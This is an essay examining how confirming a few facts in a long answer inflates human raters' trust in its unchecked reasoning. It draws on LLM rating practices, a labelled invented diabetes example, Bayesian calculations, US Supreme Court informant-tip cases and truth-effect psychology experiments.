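# How verified details inflate evaluators' trust in an entire answer

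## What happens when a reader confirms part of an answer and accepts the rest?

People who judge a long answer can seldom test all of it. They look up a date, a figure or a quotation, find it correct, and go on to judge the whole answer. Checking only some of an answer's claims is called a partial check here. Spillover is a rise in belief in the unchecked claims because the checked ones held up or merely seemed true. It is sometimes a mistake and sometimes reasonable, since a writer who gets hard facts right may also reason carefully. Psychologists, deception researchers and economists have each studied parts of the problem, mostly under other names. It now also matters in practice because AI companies pay people to score the answers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and train new models on the scores.

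### An invented example

The following case is invented, though the medical facts in it are real. A woman asks a chatbot about her mother, who is 82, lives alone, and has type 2 diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. The mother takes glipizide, a diabetes pill. Twice this year her blood sugar has dropped too low, and the second time she fell. Her latest HbA1c, a blood test of diabetes control, was 7.6%. Should she take more glipizide? The chatbot returns a page containing five checkable claims, meaning claims that a non-expert can confirm or refute by looking them up:

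1. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over roughly the last two to three months.
2. The American Diabetes Association gives below 7% as a suitable goal for many adults.
3. In 1998 *The Lancet* published the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, a trial in 3,867 people with a new diagnosis of type 2 diabetes.
4. Tighter blood-sugar control in that trial cut complications of the small blood vessels by about 25%.
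5. Glipizide works by making the pancreas release more insulin.

According to the page, 7.6% is too high and tighter control prevents complications, so the mother should ask her doctor for a higher dose until she is below 7%.

All five claims are true, but the recommendation is bad. The median age in the trial was 54, and the benefit took years to appear. For older people with several illnesses, the same association accepts a looser goal of below 8%, which the mother already meets. Claim 5 counts against the advice, because a drug that makes the body release more insulin can lower blood sugar too far, and hers has already dropped too low twice.

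A rater (a person who scores or compares answers) with no medical training could confirm five of the page's claims with five searches. None of those searches would test the step from "many adults" to this adult. The looser goal is on the web too, but the answer never mentions it, and knowing to search for it is most of the expertise. Software can miss the same kind of problem. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), an automated checker for data-driven articles did well on claims that data could settle, but across 79 verdicts it never flagged the claim that needed contextual judgment.

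When language models give bad medical answers, they more often misapply facts to the patient than get the facts wrong. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), a clinician graded medication reviews for 277 patients in England, written by a model released in August 2025. The model flagged every patient who had a problem, but it got all the issues and remedies right for only 46.9% of patients. Failures of contextual reasoning outnumbered factual errors six to one, and the model repeatedly applied standard guidelines without adjusting them for the patient. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test built from real medical cases, found a similar pattern. Among the 100 worst answers of each leading model, 35–48% of the errors came from neglecting the patient's context and 22–32% from overgeneralising guidelines, while invented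 facts and gaps in knowledge each accounted for 8% or less. An AI model classified these errors, and the answers still had factual problems. GPT-5.2, the best model in the test, failed about 38% of the criteria for accuracy. Even so, a rater who looks up the facts in a bad medical answer from a leading model is probably checking the wrong part of it.

### Who raters are, and why they check only part

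Some raters are ordinary users whom a chat service asks to pick the better of two answers, while others are paid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker in India whose task on the platform Outlier was to analyse, validate and compare two answers. More highly qualified people now do much of the paid work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists corporate staff facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent recipients of advanced degrees among them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows a content marketer who lost her work to AI and joined Mercor, a company that sells training data. On one project, she and several hundred others wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of scoring criteria. On the next, she graded chatbot conversations against criteria.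 Mercor says it has about 30,000 professionals on its platform each week.

Paid raters work under time limits. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a newspaper account of a woman who rated Google's Gemini models and whose time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. If each search took two minutes, confirming the five claims in the diabetes answer would take 10 of her 15 minutes.

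Expertise is also scarce and expensive. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, 15 minutes on one legal answer costs $100. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes raters with the expertise to judge long texts as notoriously hard to hire. In December 2024, Google reportedly told contract raters to stop skipping prompts outside their field, rate the parts they understood, and note that they lacked expertise in the subject, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. This comes close to telling raters to check only part of an answer. Google replied that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

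Unpaid readers also skip some checks. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used chatbots, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. These self-reports are about whole outputs, so they don't show how much of any one answer people checked. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) provides more direct evidence from 10,536 messages in students' ChatGPT histories. Some students challenged an answer's specifics while accepting its structure, a habit described in the study as "trust the form, verify the content". Only 7 of the 36 students showed this kind of checking.

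The parts of an answer that people leave unchecked are not a random sample of it. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study based on self-reported data, found that verification tended to weaken as problems required more complex reasoning. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), which evaluated AI advice on type 2 diabetes, concludes that lay patients have limited means of telling whether fluent advice is clinically valid. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for literature reviews said they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking, and this trust was higher among those who expected the tool to save more time.

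Ratings become training data in a fairly simple way. For each prompt a company collects two answers and a label for the better one. It then fits a reward model, a model that learns from such labels to predict which answers raters prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the usual assumption is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

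so equal scores mean a coin flip and a wide gap means near certainty. The company then trains a chat model to write answers that score highly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that prompts have become so diverse that they may cover topics the hired annotators do not know. The label records only which answer won. A vote for the diabetes answer after five successful searches therefore weighs as much as the opposite vote from a diabetes specialist, and whatever inflates ratings can pass into the trained model.

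### Present, marked and confirmed details

Studies of trust in AI answers cover three situations, which are easy to confuse because the reader may see nearly the same page in each.

In most experiments, including those that add an explanation to an answer, the rater reads details such as the 3,867 patients without looking anything up. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that, in hiring decisions, participants who watched the AI's reasoning stream across the screen trusted it more than those who watched a spinner for a matching time. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants trusted an AI-written explanation no more than source passages, yet its presence seemed to raise their trust in the AI that had written the answer. This looks like spillover from material that participants had not necessarily confirmed.

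Details may also carry a mark of verification, such as a citation, a tick or a "double-checked" label. With these marks, someone other than the rater vouches for the claim, or appears to. A mark can raise trust even when no check supports it. A participant in *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), which tried out an AI tool with several verification features, said that having a way to compare answers increased their trust even when the double-check result was unavailable. Summarising earlier experiments, Ryser and colleagues write that people tend to trust answers with references even if the references are irrelevant or fabricated, and that trust typically falls once readers check the references and find them inaccurate.

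Finally, the rater may have confirmed the details personally, as in the diabetes example. This case has the least evidence. A direct test would give everyone the same text, randomly assign people to look up the facts or only read them, and then ask how much they believe the recommendation. Direct experiments on checking are rare. Aslett et al., in *Do Your Own Research*, studied people who searched online to evaluate news, but they measured belief in the story itself rather than in parts of an answer that nobody looked up. For AI answers, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, note that little research exists even on how people check in everyday settings. Results about present or marked details can still bear on confirmed ones, but only with an argument for why they should carry over.

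### Three routes from the checked to the unchecked

The argument depends on how trust spreads, and there are at least three candidates.

One possible explanation is that the rater treats the five confirmed claims as a track record and infers that the source is reliable, so the recommendation is probably right too. People do weigh sources in this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, the same testimony raised belief in a claim when it came from a reliable source and lowered it when it came from an unreliable one, but participants didn't check anything themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test with a visible track record. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot. In one experiment, the chatbot argued for the right answer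 in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant felt sure of. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% of those whose chatbot had a good record abandoned their correct answer in the fifth, compared with 21% of those whose chatbot had a bad record. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which is not a reliable difference.

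So four confirmed successes can make people more likely to accept a fifth claim that is false. However, the experimenters supplied the confirmation, and the successes were separate answers, not parts of one. The gap may also come more from lost trust than from gained trust. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues found that chatbots won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation and 90% after four correct ones, a rise too small to be significant. In a comparison they ran afterwards, with true and false positions better balanced, the rate rose from 74% to 90%. Errors don't always reduce trust in the system, either. The students in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* corrected individual errors but rarely went on to question the system's reliability.

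A feeling of truth may also explain the added trust. Processing fluency is the felt ease of reading, recalling or picturing something, and people often take it as a sign that the thing is true. For instance, they rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones. Truthiness is a feeling of truth that comes from material that gives no evidence for the claim. A rater who has read "3,867" in the answer and again on the journal's page may find the whole argument more familiar, and may mistake that familiarity for soundness. This explanation doesn't require the rater to believe anything about the writer's competence.

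The last is the halo effect, in which one good quality, or an overall impression, influences judgments of separate qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces it to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920 and notes that it appears even when people have sufficient evidence that the qualities are independent. Accuracy in the five claims could make the rater see the page as a good answer and therefore assume that its reasoning is good. Polish could do the same. Participants in *CRiDiT* (2026) reported that structure, clarity and tone affected how reliable an AI's output seemed even where the content was correct. One lost trust because of imprecise legal terms while acknowledging that translation might have caused them. That reaction is hard to explain as a careful inference about the source, although a remark in a questionnaire isn't enough to rule that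 out.

The three accounts make different predictions about the same rater:

| Change to the situation | Reliability inference | Feeling of truth | Halo effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone could have got the checked facts right | Spillover vanishes | Spillover remains | Spillover remains if the answer still impresses |
| The rater reads the details but checks none | Little spillover, unless the rater already knows the facts | Spillover remains | Spillover remains |
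| One check fails | Belief in the rest falls | Belief in the rest changes little | Scores fall for unrelated qualities too, such as clarity |

The top row is the most useful for distinguishing between the accounts. A careless source and a careful one will both explain correctly what HbA1c measures, so confirming claim 1 gives the rater almost no reason to think the source is one rather than the other. A chatbot with a search tool can copy the exact patient count in claim 3 from the journal's summary with no more skill than the rater needs to confirm it, although the number looks more impressive. This is a problem for the view that spillover is a sensible inference, because the claims a non-expert can check in two minutes will often be the ones that any source with a search engine would get right.

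## When is it reasonable to trust the rest after checking some of it?

Checking a date can give the rater evidence about the writer, even though it doesn't support the argument that the date appears in. If careful writers get dates right more often than careless ones, a correct date makes it somewhat more likely that the writer was careful, and careful writers probably reason better too. Spillover is a reasonable inference only for this reason. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much extra trust the correct date justifies.

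### A worked example

Suppose an answer is equally likely to come from a careful source or a careless one. Careful sources get 95% of checkable facts right and reason soundly 90% of the time. Careless sources get 70% of those facts right and reason soundly 40% of the time. Before checking anything, a rater should put the chance of sound reasoning at 65%, the average of 90% and 40%.

The rater looks up three facts and all three are right. A careful source manages that with probability $0.95^3 \approx 0.857$ and a careless one with probability $0.70^3 = 0.343$, so

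$$P(\text{careful}\mid\text{3 right}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.857}{0.5\times 0.857+0.5\times 0.343}\approx 0.714.$$

The chance of sound reasoning is then

$$0.714\times 0.90+0.286\times 0.40\approx 0.757,$$

or about 76%. Three searches have justified 11 points of extra trust in reasoning that nobody has tested. Other results give other numbers:

| Careless sources' accuracy on facts | Result of the checks | Chance that the source is careful | Chance that the reasoning is sound |
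| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | No checks yet | 50% | 65% |
| 70% | 3 right | 71% | 76% |
| 70% | 5 right | 82% | 81% |
| 70% | 2 right, 1 wrong | 23% | 52% |
| 70% | 1 wrong | 14% | 47% |
| 95% | 3 right | 50% | 65% |
| 98% | 3 right | 48% | 64% |

The last column can't pass 90%, however many facts the rater confirms, because even careful sources reason badly one time in ten. Careless sources here get a fact wrong six times as often as careful ones, so one error lowers trust more than three correct facts raise it.

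The calculation assumes that, for a given kind of source, each fact is right or wrong independently of the others and of the reasoning. This assumption overstates how much trust the rater's checks justify. In the diabetes answer, the number of patients and the 25% reduction in complications come from the same trial, and a source that copied one summary of it would get both right. Confirming both is therefore weaker evidence than confirming two unrelated facts.

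A rater who scores the whole answer can gain more confidence than the table shows, because the checks also remove doubt about the checked facts themselves. Suppose a good answer needs all three facts to be right and the reasoning to be sound. The chance of that is about 45% before the checks and 76% after the facts are confirmed. About two thirds of the rise comes from confirming the facts, which isn't spillover. A rater can therefore be right to raise an answer's score after checking its facts, even when the checks are no evidence about the reasoning.

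### When the inference works

The rise in the chance of sound reasoning is the product of two differences:

$$(s_1-s_0)\times\big[P(\text{careful}\mid\text{checks})-P(\text{careful})\big],$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the rates at which careful and careless sources reason soundly. In the example this is $0.50\times 0.214\approx 0.107$. If either difference is zero, there is nothing to gain. So people who are careful with facts must also reason better, and the checks must help to tell them apart from careless people.

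If careless sources also get 95% of facts right, finding a correct fact leaves the chance of sound reasoning at 65%. If they get 98% right, the chance falls to about 64%. The second case is plausible, since a good doctor writing from memory may misdate a trial that a chatbot with poorer judgment dates correctly. If most of the sources a rater meets are like these two, a perfect set of facts is weak evidence against the reasoning. Correct facts support trust in the reasoning only if they are more common in well-reasoned answers than in badly reasoned ones.

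It also matters how the three facts were chosen. If they were picked because they were true, a careless source would pass as surely as a careful one, so the rater couldn't learn from the result which kind she had. This can happen when the writer picks facts that will pass a check, or when the rater looks up only what she already half remembers. Choosing at random among the checkable claims avoids this problem.

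Checks are also useful only if they can catch false claims. If the rater misses half of all false claims, perhaps because she accepts a near match or lands on a page with the same mistake, a careful source passes each check 97.5% of the time and a careless one 85%. Three passes then raise the chance of sound reasoning from 65% to only 70%. If she misses every false claim, the chance stays at 65%.

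For the same reason, a rater shouldn't expect checking to raise her trust on average. In the original example, all three facts turn out right about 60% of the time, and her trust rises to 76%. In the other 40% of cases, at least one is wrong, and her trust should fall to 49% on average. Weighted by how often they occur, these outcomes average to the 65% she started with. If she raises her trust after successes but only corrects the mistake after a failure, her trust will rise over many answers without justification. Some of the students in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* seem to have treated individual errors this way.

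### Inflated trust

From here on, "inflated trust" means trust in the unchecked reasoning beyond what this calculation supports. If the rater in the example ends up 85% sure that the reasoning is sound, her trust has risen by 20 points, of which 11 are justified and 9 are inflation. If careless sources also get 95% of facts right, all 20 are inflation. Trust can also be lower than the calculated figure, for instance when a rater confirms three hard facts but gives the source no credit for them.

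The calculation has to use the real rates for the sources the rater deals with, not the rates she assumes. Someone who learned from human writers that exact figures are a sign of care may calculate correctly and still trust a chatbot too much, because her estimate of how often a careless source gets figures right is out of date. An experiment in which trust rises after a check therefore shows spillover but does not by itself show inflation. To show inflation, the experimenter needs either an estimate of how closely accuracy and sound reasoning go together, or a design in which the checked facts plainly can't separate good sources from bad ones.

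### Judging a source without checking anything

The example treats the three facts as settled. Philosophers have mostly studied a harder case, in which the listener can check nothing and has to judge the claim and the speaker together. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two models of it. In the simpler one, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which asserts the claim with some fixed probability $a$ whether or not it is true. Say the listener beforehand gives the claim probability $h$ and gives the source probability $r$ of being reliable. On hearing the source assert the claim, she should change $r$ to

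$$r'=\frac{hr}{hr+(1-r)a}.$$

In this model, trust rises exactly when $h>a$, that is, when the listener thought the claim more likely to be true than an unreliable source was to assert it. Take $r=0.5$, $a=0.5$ and a claim she already thinks is 80% likely. Hearing the claim raises her trust in the source from 50% to 62% and her belief in the claim from 80% to 92%, although she has looked nothing up. If she had confirmed the claim, her trust would have reached 67%. The unchecked claim therefore raises her trust more than two-thirds as much as a confirmed one would.

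Much depends on $a$, which corresponds to the careless source's accuracy in the worked example. Bovens and Hartmann use 0.5 as a default, like a coin toss. But a poor chatbot's mistakes usually sound plausible, so $a$ should be high for a plausible claim. Once $a$ reaches 0.8, the listener in the example has no reason to trust the source more than before.

Revising trust by how well a report fits one's own beliefs also helps very little. The other model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, lets a source's reliability range from always right to always wrong. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, had simulated agents that use Olsson's model, and Merdes and colleagues added a version of the Bovens–Hartmann model. Each agent heard ten reports from one source on whether a single claim was true, and revised both its belief and its trust after each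 report. For comparison, another agent kept its trust fixed at about two thirds. When the agents had no prior knowledge of the claim, they all ended up with about equally accurate beliefs, whatever the source's true reliability. None of them discovered a consistent liar, because they trusted the source somewhat at first and came to believe its lies, so later lies agreed with what they already believed. Telling the agents how often such claims are true improved their estimates of the source's reliability, but did comparatively little for the accuracy of their beliefs.

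Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem when the listener has no comparable past reports to check against what actually happened. This supports partial checks, because even three lookups let a reader compare claims with the facts, and no amount of consistency or plausibility can replace that. People may still rely on plausibility. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their belief in a hypothesis and in the source's reliability, and found support for the Bovens–Hartmann model. Their study concerned reports that people received, not facts they looked up.

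Being reliable at reporting evidence is different from being reliable at judging it. Merdes and colleagues discuss the difference between a doctor who says that you have a disease and one who says that your blood test shows a raised marker. The second doctor only passes on evidence, so the concern is whether she does so faithfully. In the diabetes answer, the five checkable claims are like the blood test result, and the recommendation is like the diagnosis. If a source reports evidence well but judges it poorly, $s_1$ and $s_0$ are close together, and confirming the facts gives little reason to trust the recommendation. Judges in the United States reached a similar distinction in a very different kind of case.

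### Confirmed details in police tips

Police are in the rater's position when an informant gives them several innocent details about a person, which they can confirm, and also accuses that person of a crime. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "probable cause" for a search warrant, and the Supreme Court has ruled more than once on whether confirmed innocent details can help establish it.

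An early case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Draper v. United States* (1959). A paid informant, whose information had always been accurate, told a narcotics agent in Denver that James Draper would return from Chicago by train on one of two mornings with three ounces of heroin. He also described Draper's build, clothes, tan zipper bag and fast walk. On the second morning, the agent saw a man who matched the whole description get off a Chicago train, arrested him and found the heroin. The majority held that because the agent had personally verified everything except the heroin, he had reasonable grounds to believe that part too. Justice William Douglas dissented, writing that the officers didn't know what the informant's accusation was based on and hadn't tried to find out.

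The U.S. Supreme Court then became stricter. After *Aguilar v. Texas* in 1964, police who relied on an informant had to give a magistrate some reason to think that he was credible or his information reliable (later judges called this "veracity"), and some account of how he knew it (his "basis of knowledge"). In *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), an informant had told the FBI that William Spinelli was taking bets over two telephones, and had given their numbers. Agents watched Spinelli visit an apartment, and phone company records showed that both telephones were there. The majority found this insufficient because the informant could have picked up such a thin story from a remark in a bar, and the confirmed facts showed only that Spinelli could have used the phones for something.

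Justice Byron White, who joined the majority but wrote separately, doubted that verifying nine facts could make a "tenth and critical fact" probable enough for a warrant. The nine facts in *Draper*, such as the suspect's brisk walk and zipper bag, were not themselves evidence of heroin. They mattered only because they bore on the informant's reliability. White accepted that they showed the informant hadn't made up his story. But if an informant reports gambling equipment in Apartment 607 and then describes Apartment 201 in accurate detail, being right about 201 hardly makes him more believable about 607.

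In White's other, harder example, an informant says there are narcotics in a safe in Apartment 300, and the manager confirms everything about the apartment except what is in the safe. White doubted that this made the claim about the narcotics appreciably more believable. The informant might have heard about them from someone unknown or inferred them from circumstances a magistrate would find inadequate. If the informant described the room correctly but guessed badly about the safe, the tip would have the same fault as the diabetes answer.

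Fourteen years later, in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court took the more generous view. Police near Chicago had received an anonymous letter saying that Sue Gates would drive to Florida and leave the car there to be loaded with drugs, and that her husband, Lance, would fly down a few days later and drive it back. Officers confirmed that Lance flew to West Palm Beach, went to a motel room in his wife's name and drove north with a woman the next morning. A judge issued a warrant based on this, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car. The Court's majority upheld the warrant and replaced the two requirements with a single judgment of all the circumstances, in which strength on one point could make up for weakness on another.

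In support, the majority quoted White's words from *Spinelli*, that an informant who is "right about some things" is "more probably right about other facts". White had written that sentence to describe an argument he doubted. He still voted to uphold the warrant in *Gates*, under the old test. He explained that corroboration could sometimes show how an informant knew something, and that his concern was with confirmed details that in no way suggest the informant had good grounds for the accusation. The Gateses' unusual travel plans did suggest such grounds, because a stranger would have been unlikely to know them.

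The Court's majority also made that argument, which is better than the general claim about being right. The majority distinguished easily obtained facts about the present from other people's future actions, which outsiders can't ordinarily predict. In the terms of the worked example, the Court was asking how often an uninformed source would have got the same details right, not whether the confirmed behaviour was innocent.

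In *Alabama v. White* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a police stop based on a partly verified anonymous tip. The caller said that Vanessa White would leave an apartment building at a certain time in a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken taillight, drive to Dobey's Motel, and have about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case. The police found the car, watched her drive the most direct route towards the motel and stopped her just short of it. The Court gave little weight to the description of the car, since anyone could have seen it parked outside. It relied on the predicted journey, because few people know another person's itinerary. The Court still called the case close, even though the police needed only "reasonable suspicion" for a brief stop, a lower standard than probable cause.

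A tip that describes a person without predicting what they will do is weaker still. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller had reported that a young black male in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in a brief that a stop and frisk are generally justified when police promptly confirm the innocent details of such a tip. The Court unanimously held that an anonymous report of a gun is not enough by itself. Anyone who could see the bus stop could have described the shirt, so confirming that detail was not evidence that the caller knew about a gun.

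### Objections to the courts' reasoning

Someone who knows a detail that only an insider could know may still not know whether the rest of the claim is true. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Alabama v. White*, noted that neighbours often know when a commuter leaves and where she is going, but usually don't know what is in her briefcase. For all the record showed, Vanessa White might have worked the evening shift at the motel, and someone with a grudge could have made the same prediction. Stevens was questioning the gap between $s_1$ and $s_0$. The correct prediction separated people who knew her routine from strangers, but people who know a routine may know little more than strangers do about cocaine. The accusation was only roughly right. The attaché case held marijuana, and the cocaine was in her purse and weighed three milligrams, about a ten-thousandth of an ounce.

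Justice William Brennan made a related objection in *Gates*. He argued that an informant who is right about most things is probably honest, but that this doesn't show he got his information reliably. The majority answered that the two issues are intertwined and that a strong showing on one can make up for a weak one on the other. White replied that, if this were so, the bare word of an honest and experienced officer should be enough for a warrant, and the Court had repeatedly refused to accept that. A good record for honesty can't replace an account of how someone reached a conclusion. For a rater, this is the strongest argument in the case law against inferring from correct facts that a recommendation is sound, although it concerns what should justify a search, which is only partly a question of probability.

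The treatment of errors in *Gates* is another weak point. The letter predicted that Sue would fly home from Florida, but she drove north with her husband. Stevens thought this mattered a good deal. Under the predicted plan one of the couple was always at home, perhaps to guard the drugs supposedly in the basement, while the real journey looked more like an ordinary trip. The majority replied, correctly, that informants need not be infallible, but that doesn't settle how much an error should lower trust in the rest of the letter. In the worked example, two passed checks and one failed check leave the reasoning less trustworthy than no checks at all. Those figures don't transfer to anonymous letters, and the majority could fairly say that a well-informed letter writer might get a return flight wrong. Even so, anyone who counts successful predictions as evidence for a source has to count failed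 ones against it.

The standard of proof also differs. The officers in these cases used the confirmed details to justify a search, which was itself a further check, and a court can reasonably allow a search on evidence too weak for a conviction. A rater who accepts a recommendation because the facts around it were correct usually checks nothing further, so she needs stronger evidence from her three confirmed facts than the police needed.

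Court decisions are also a poor guide to how often a corroborated tip is right. Douglas observed in *Draper* that the people who argue for stricter search rules are usually criminals who have been caught, which makes it hard for judges to rule in their favour. Stevens suspected that the discovery of the drugs in *Gates* had influenced the majority's view of the warrant. Defendants ask courts to exclude evidence only when the police have found some, so the reported cases largely leave out travellers whom officers searched on equally detailed tips without finding anything.

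## Do concrete details make a claim feel true before anyone checks it?

An answer can become more convincing without the rater drawing any conclusion about its source. The diabetes answer names a journal and gives a patient count, and those details may make it feel truer. Psychologists have studied such feelings since the 1970s, mostly by showing people trivia statements and varying something irrelevant to their truth. Participants looked nothing up and saw no marks of verification, so the results apply to the presence of details, not their verification.

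### How ease turns into belief

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people process a claim. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists high-contrast print, legible handwriting, clear sound and a familiar accent among the cues that increase it. A picture can also make a claim easier to imagine, and an earlier reading can make it easier to take in. Readers notice the ease but not its cause, and mistake it for a sign that the claim is true, which psychologists call misattribution. They then believe the claim more, although they have learned nothing new about it.

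Trusting a claim because it is easy to process can be reasonable. People probably repeat true statements more often than false ones, so familiarity is some evidence of truth. If that is why people rely on familiarity, they should rely on it less where falsehoods are common, or even treat it as a sign that a claim is false. *“Questioning” the truth effect* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which people judging fake news rated repeated information as more fake than new information.

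Print colour provides a simple test, because nobody thinks that blue statements are more accurate than yellow ones. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, used statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". On a white screen, Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 of these statements, some in blue or red, which stood out well, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stood out less. The students judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones more often than that. The effect was small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.13. (Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.)

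Even that small effect may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, varied the colour contrast of statements in two online studies. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster but didn't judge them any truer. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect of contrast looked less robust than researchers had thought. So a statement can be easier to read without seeming truer, which is a problem for the simplest version of the fluency explanation.

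### Statements that people have seen before

Repetition has a larger and much better established effect. In the standard experiment, people read a list of statements and later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, whether or not they are true. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, combined 51 studies of this "truth effect". Ratings of the same statement rose by about 0.39 standard deviations between the first and second encounters, and repeated statements scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher than new ones.

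*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) is the best single test, and a journal reviewed its plan before any data were collected. British adults sorted 64 obscure trivia statements by topic, then rated the truth of some of them, mixed with new statements, on a seven-point scale. After a day, a week and a month, they rated other statements from the list, again mixed with new ones. Among the 567 people in the analysis, repeated statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Overall, about 85% of participants rated repeated statements higher on average.

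This pattern only partly fits the idea of misattribution. Ease should fade with time, and the effect did shrink. But people should also discount the ease when its cause is obvious, and the effect was largest in the first session, when participants had read the list only minutes earlier and the cause was most obvious. Henderson and colleagues point out this difficulty, although they didn't design the study to decide between explanations.

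Other explanations rely less on ease. Someone may recognise a statement and reason that she must have read it somewhere, or the first reading may strengthen the links in memory between the things it mentions. Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach compared statements that people had read before with statements that the experimenters only described as repeated. In two experiments with 468 people, actual repetition had the larger effect, so rereading a statement seems to add something beyond knowing that it is old. Response times also suggest a mixture of processes. In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, people read repeated questions faster, leaned towards answering "true", and seemed to accumulate support for that answer more quickly.

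### Photographs and irrelevant descriptions

A photograph can add detail to a claim without adding evidence. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of celebrities and gave them three seconds to judge a claim about each. Half the students judged "This famous person is alive" and the other half judged "This famous person is dead". Half of the names came with a photo of the celebrity at work. John Key, then prime minister of New Zealand, appeared at a podium with microphones and a flag, for example. Such a photo doesn't show whether he has since died. Yet photos made students more inclined to answer "true" to either claim, so the effect wasn't just that photos made people seem alive.

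The effect appeared in samples of 92 and 48 students. In both, it was significant for unfamiliar names but not for familiar ones, though only the smaller sample showed a reliable difference between the two kinds of name. In a further experiment, 70 students judged trivia claims, for example that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches, with or without a photo of the nuts. Photos again raised belief. The effect was clearest for hard claims, which people get right only about half the time, although the difference between hard and easy claims was not significant. If the pattern is real, raters who work outside their field may be more susceptible to the effect.

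The experiment most relevant to written answers replaced photos with words. Newman and colleagues gave some of 54 students a short description of what each photo showed, such as "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium" for Key. The descriptions raised belief in claims about unfamiliar celebrities roughly as much as the photos did, so trust in photographs can't be the whole explanation. Newman and colleagues suggest that such details help people generate "pseudoevidence", meaning thoughts and images that seem to support the claim. They couldn't tell whether people were persuaded by the pseudoevidence itself or by how easily it came to mind. Either could happen with the diabetes answer. A patient count helps the reader picture a large and careful trial, but it gives no information about whether the result applies to a frail woman of 82.

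Later work has mostly reproduced the effect of photos, at a modest size. King-Nyberg's 2025 thesis, *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, reports six preregistered experiments (with plans recorded in advance) involving about 1,750 people in total. Five found the effect, with a d of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. In one, people judged 66% of claims true with a photo and 63% without. The experiment that found no effect probably had too few participants to detect one this small. One of the researchers behind the 2012 paper supervised the thesis, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

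In the same experiments, a photo affected judgments much less than a previous reading did. Some participants read all the claims once, did puzzles for a few minutes and then judged them, while others judged them at first sight. In the experiment just described, people who had read the claims before judged 73% of them true, compared with 56% for people who had not, a difference of 17 percentage points. The photo made a difference of 3 points. Seeing only the photos beforehand barely changed participants' judgments.

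The photo effect can also disappear or reverse, and it seems to depend on contrast. In *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, Newman, Garry and colleagues found the effect when the same person judged some claims with related photos and some without. They found no reliable effect when each person saw only one kind of claim, though King-Nyberg notes that this design may have been too weak to detect it. Unrelated photos sometimes lowered belief. A rater who compares a detailed answer with one that lacks details sees the kind of contrast that produced the effect, while a rater who sees only detailed answers may not be affected. This is an extrapolation, because no one in these experiments judged whole answers.

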